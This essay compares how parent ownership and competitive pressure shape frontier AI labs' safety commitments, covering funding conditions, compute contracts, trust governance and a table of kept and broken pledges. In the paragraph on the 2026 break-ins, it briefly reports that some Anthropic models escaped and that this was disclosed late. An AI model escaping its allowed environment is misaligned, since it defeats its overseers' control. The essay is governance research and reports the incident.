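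Anthropic dropped its written policy of pausing, then paused anyway in late 2026. Anyone who judged the company only by its documents would have expected it not to pause. It did better than it had promised, but people outside the company can't rely on it to pause again because it no longer promises to.

### How investors and suppliers press a lab without a parent

A lab without a parent still needs other people's money and chips, and those who provide them can press it in several ways.

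Investors can influence a company without a board seat by attaching conditions to their money. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the sum to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI was then negotiating with two attorneys general over how much control its nonprofit would keep, and a delay could cost it up to $20 billion.

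Long contracts for computing power work more slowly. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) up to $120.5 billion by some time in 2029. The payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so payments to this one supplier would take more than half of that.

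If Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, it would still owe SpaceXAI roughly $4.3 billion for that period, whether or not it was training anything. It could use the chips to serve existing customers, but the revenue it expected from the new model would arrive later while its payments stayed on schedule. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, slower growth could make Anthropic default on its loans, because its income depends mostly on how much customers use its models and many of its costs are fixed.

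Anthropic could afford several such delays. thezvi calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which raised another $81 billion. A long pause would put it under serious pressure if sales fell at the same time. Its financial margin is also smaller than its cash alone would indicate, because thezvi estimates its total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, all sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it by building their own models. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing or in access to chips. This could put pressure on Anthropic's safety testing even if the supplier never mentioned safety. If a supplier gave its own lab the next delivery of chips, Anthropic would have to catch up with less computing power, and an extra month of testing would seem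 harder to justify.

Public shareholders have a subtler effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, so many would lose a great deal if the share price fell. They could also afford to resign in protest more easily than someone with a mortgage and no shares.

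Any one founder can block the dissolution of the trust, which makes the rule on dissolving it stronger than it may look. Outside shareholders have less power to defend the trust. They can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Few investors could afford such a stake in a company worth about $1 trillion.

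A parent company has all these kinds of influence over its lab and can also give it orders. An investor or supplier has to bargain with the lab, which can look for a replacement. Anthropic can use competition among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI to get better terms, but Google DeepMind can't because it has one source of money and chips.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main commitments and what became of them. Google's 2018 pledge on weapons is included for comparison.

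| Lab | Parent at the time | Commitment | Who could change it | Pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | No AI for weapons | Google | Military contracts that rivals would take | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| FAIR and Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Open release of models | Zuckerberg | Stronger rivals, rising costs | Partial retreat from 2025 |
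| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Safety tests before release | Meta | Stronger rivals | Meta says it delayed a Muse model by months |
| Microsoft, with OpenAI | Not applicable | Joint board approves major releases | Both companies | Race with Google in search | Microsoft ran a test in India without approval |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Stop work on any uncontrollable system | Microsoft | None known | Untested |
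| Amazon's AGI unit | Amazon | No release above a critical threshold without safeguards | Amazon | None known | Untested |
| xAI | None until 2026 | Public benefit status; a final safety policy by May 2025 | Musk | Catching up with rivals | Status dropped by 2024; policy three months late |
| Hugging Face | Nvidia, once the sale closes | Open to all models and chips | Nvidia | None yet | Untested |
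| OpenAI | None | Nonprofit board has final control | The board | Staff and Microsoft | Altman back in five days |
| OpenAI | None | 20 percent of computing power for a safety team | OpenAI's managers | Demand for chips | Reportedly never delivered |
| OpenAI | None | Safeguards in place before training and release | OpenAI | Incidents; close rivals | Training pauses and a shelved release in 2026 |
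| Anthropic | None | Pause if safeguards fall behind | The board, after consulting the trust | Close rivals | Promise dropped in February 2026; training delayed that autumn anyway |

Labs without a parent company broke or dropped several important commitments, so ownership by a large company cannot fully explain why commitments fail. These labs also account for most of the documented costly delays. The main exception is Meta's delay, for which the evidence is Zuckerberg's own statement.

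In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded contracts allowing any lawful use from six of these companies at about the same time, which makes their responses easier to compare. Five accepted, including OpenAI, which has no parent, and only Anthropic refused. If one of the six had refused for reasons unrelated to ownership, there would still have been a one in three chance that it had no parent, because two of them don't. The refusal is therefore poor evidence about independent labs in general, though it is good evidence about Anthropic.

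### What fits the parent, what fits competition and what fits both

Competition best explains the changes in written policies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made some safeguards or promises depend on what rivals' models can do, although OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company. In the spring of 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released important models with thin safety reports or none. If parent companies were the cause, OpenAI should have published fuller reports than the other two.

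Proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, give a rough idea of how much competition matters to the company. He wants a law to make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the company calls its own rule an experiment and applies it to any model that advances the frontier. But orders from a parent company don't explain the shorter wait, because Anthropic's own chief executive publicly favours a longer one.

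Ownership better explains who can object. Google closed DeepMind's health panel, refused the 3-3-3 board and moved the responsibility team without needing consent from anyone outside the company. OpenAI has to answer to two attorneys general about its governance. According to Sharma, Anthropic needs explicit approval from both its board and its trust before it can go ahead with a model if its main justification is that other companies' systems are already dangerous. Google can use much the same argument after an internal decision that outsiders may never hear about.

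The break-ins of 2026 also fit the view that parent companies matter. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs in July, and both then paused some training. Google did not confirm its own, which happened in May, until September, and there is no public record that it paused anything. The contrast is weakened by Anthropic's own delays, since its break-ins dated back to April and it did not reveal some escapes by its models until its October filing. Nobody outside Google knows when its managers learned of the May break-in.

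Competition and the parent company are both plausible causes of the disputes over chips. OpenAI's safety team reportedly did not get the computing power it had been promised, and Google's researchers had to queue for theirs. Competition makes chips scarce, while the parent or the lab's managers decide who gets them. Both are also plausible causes of Microsoft's test in India, because Microsoft wanted to beat Google and had enough control over the product to ignore the joint board.

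Some cases fit neither explanation well. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 even though rivals would take the work, and it published its safety reports more promptly in late 2025 as competition grew fiercer. xAI dropped its public benefit status when it had no parent company. In these cases, the founders' wishes and legal requirements seem to matter at least as much as ownership or competition.

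Competition seems to give companies most of their reasons to weaken a safety commitment, and ownership affects whether anyone can stop them. A lab that left its parent would still face competitive pressure. A law that slowed every lab equally would reduce that pressure, but it would not give Google DeepMind's staff or outsiders any more say over the decisions the law left open.

### Why the comparison is weak

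Only two of the frontier labs here have no parent company today, and both have unusual origins. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. People who care most about safety may avoid selling to a large company, in which case their labs would behave better even if independence itself had no effect. If so, Anthropic's record would reflect its founders rather than its independence, and spinning off DeepMind would not make Google more careful.

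How independent labs compare with those owned by a parent company also depends on the date chosen. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI came first, which seems to favour independence, although xAI, which also had no parent company then, was near the bottom with Meta. SpaceX bought xAI two months later, so a comparison based on ownership after the purchase would count the same grade as evidence against parent companies.

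Uneven disclosure could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic told investors about a delay of just over a month because it could matter to a company that sells little except AI. Alphabet earns so much from its other businesses that it might not need to mention a similar delay at Google DeepMind. The public therefore might not know if Google had postponed several models for safety, or if it had broken internal promises that a standalone company would have had to reveal before selling shares.

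The labs also differ in how far ahead they are. Anthropic and OpenAI led for much of 2026, and a leader can be delayed by six weeks and still be ahead. Google was behind that summer, so with the same delay it might have lost customers it had already promised a model. Anthropic's current policy explicitly links a pause to its lead.

### An event that would separate the causes

Leading labs tend to reach the same abilities within months of each other. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 five of them find that their newest models can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and none has finished its safeguards. Each would face the same danger and the same rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic held their models back while Google, Meta and xAI released theirs, ownership would look like the main cause, especially if Google's staff or outside testers had asked for a delay and parent company managers had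 refused. If all five released their models and each cited the others as its reason, competition would be the better explanation. If Meta waited and OpenAI did not, the people in charge would matter more than ownership or competition.

A law requiring all labs to observe the same waiting period would test whether the parent company or competition is the cause, because it would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting without changing who owns the labs. Researchers could then look at promises the law did not cover, such as a safety team's share of computing power. If labs inside large companies still broke those promises more often than other labs, their parent companies would be the likely reason.

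The Hugging Face sale will provide a smaller test sooner. Hugging Face will change owners in 2027, probably while the chip market stays much the same. If a model built for a rival's chips worked well on the platform before the sale and noticeably worse a year after it, with no technical reason for the difference, it would be hard to blame competition alone, because Nvidia had the same competitors before the purchase.
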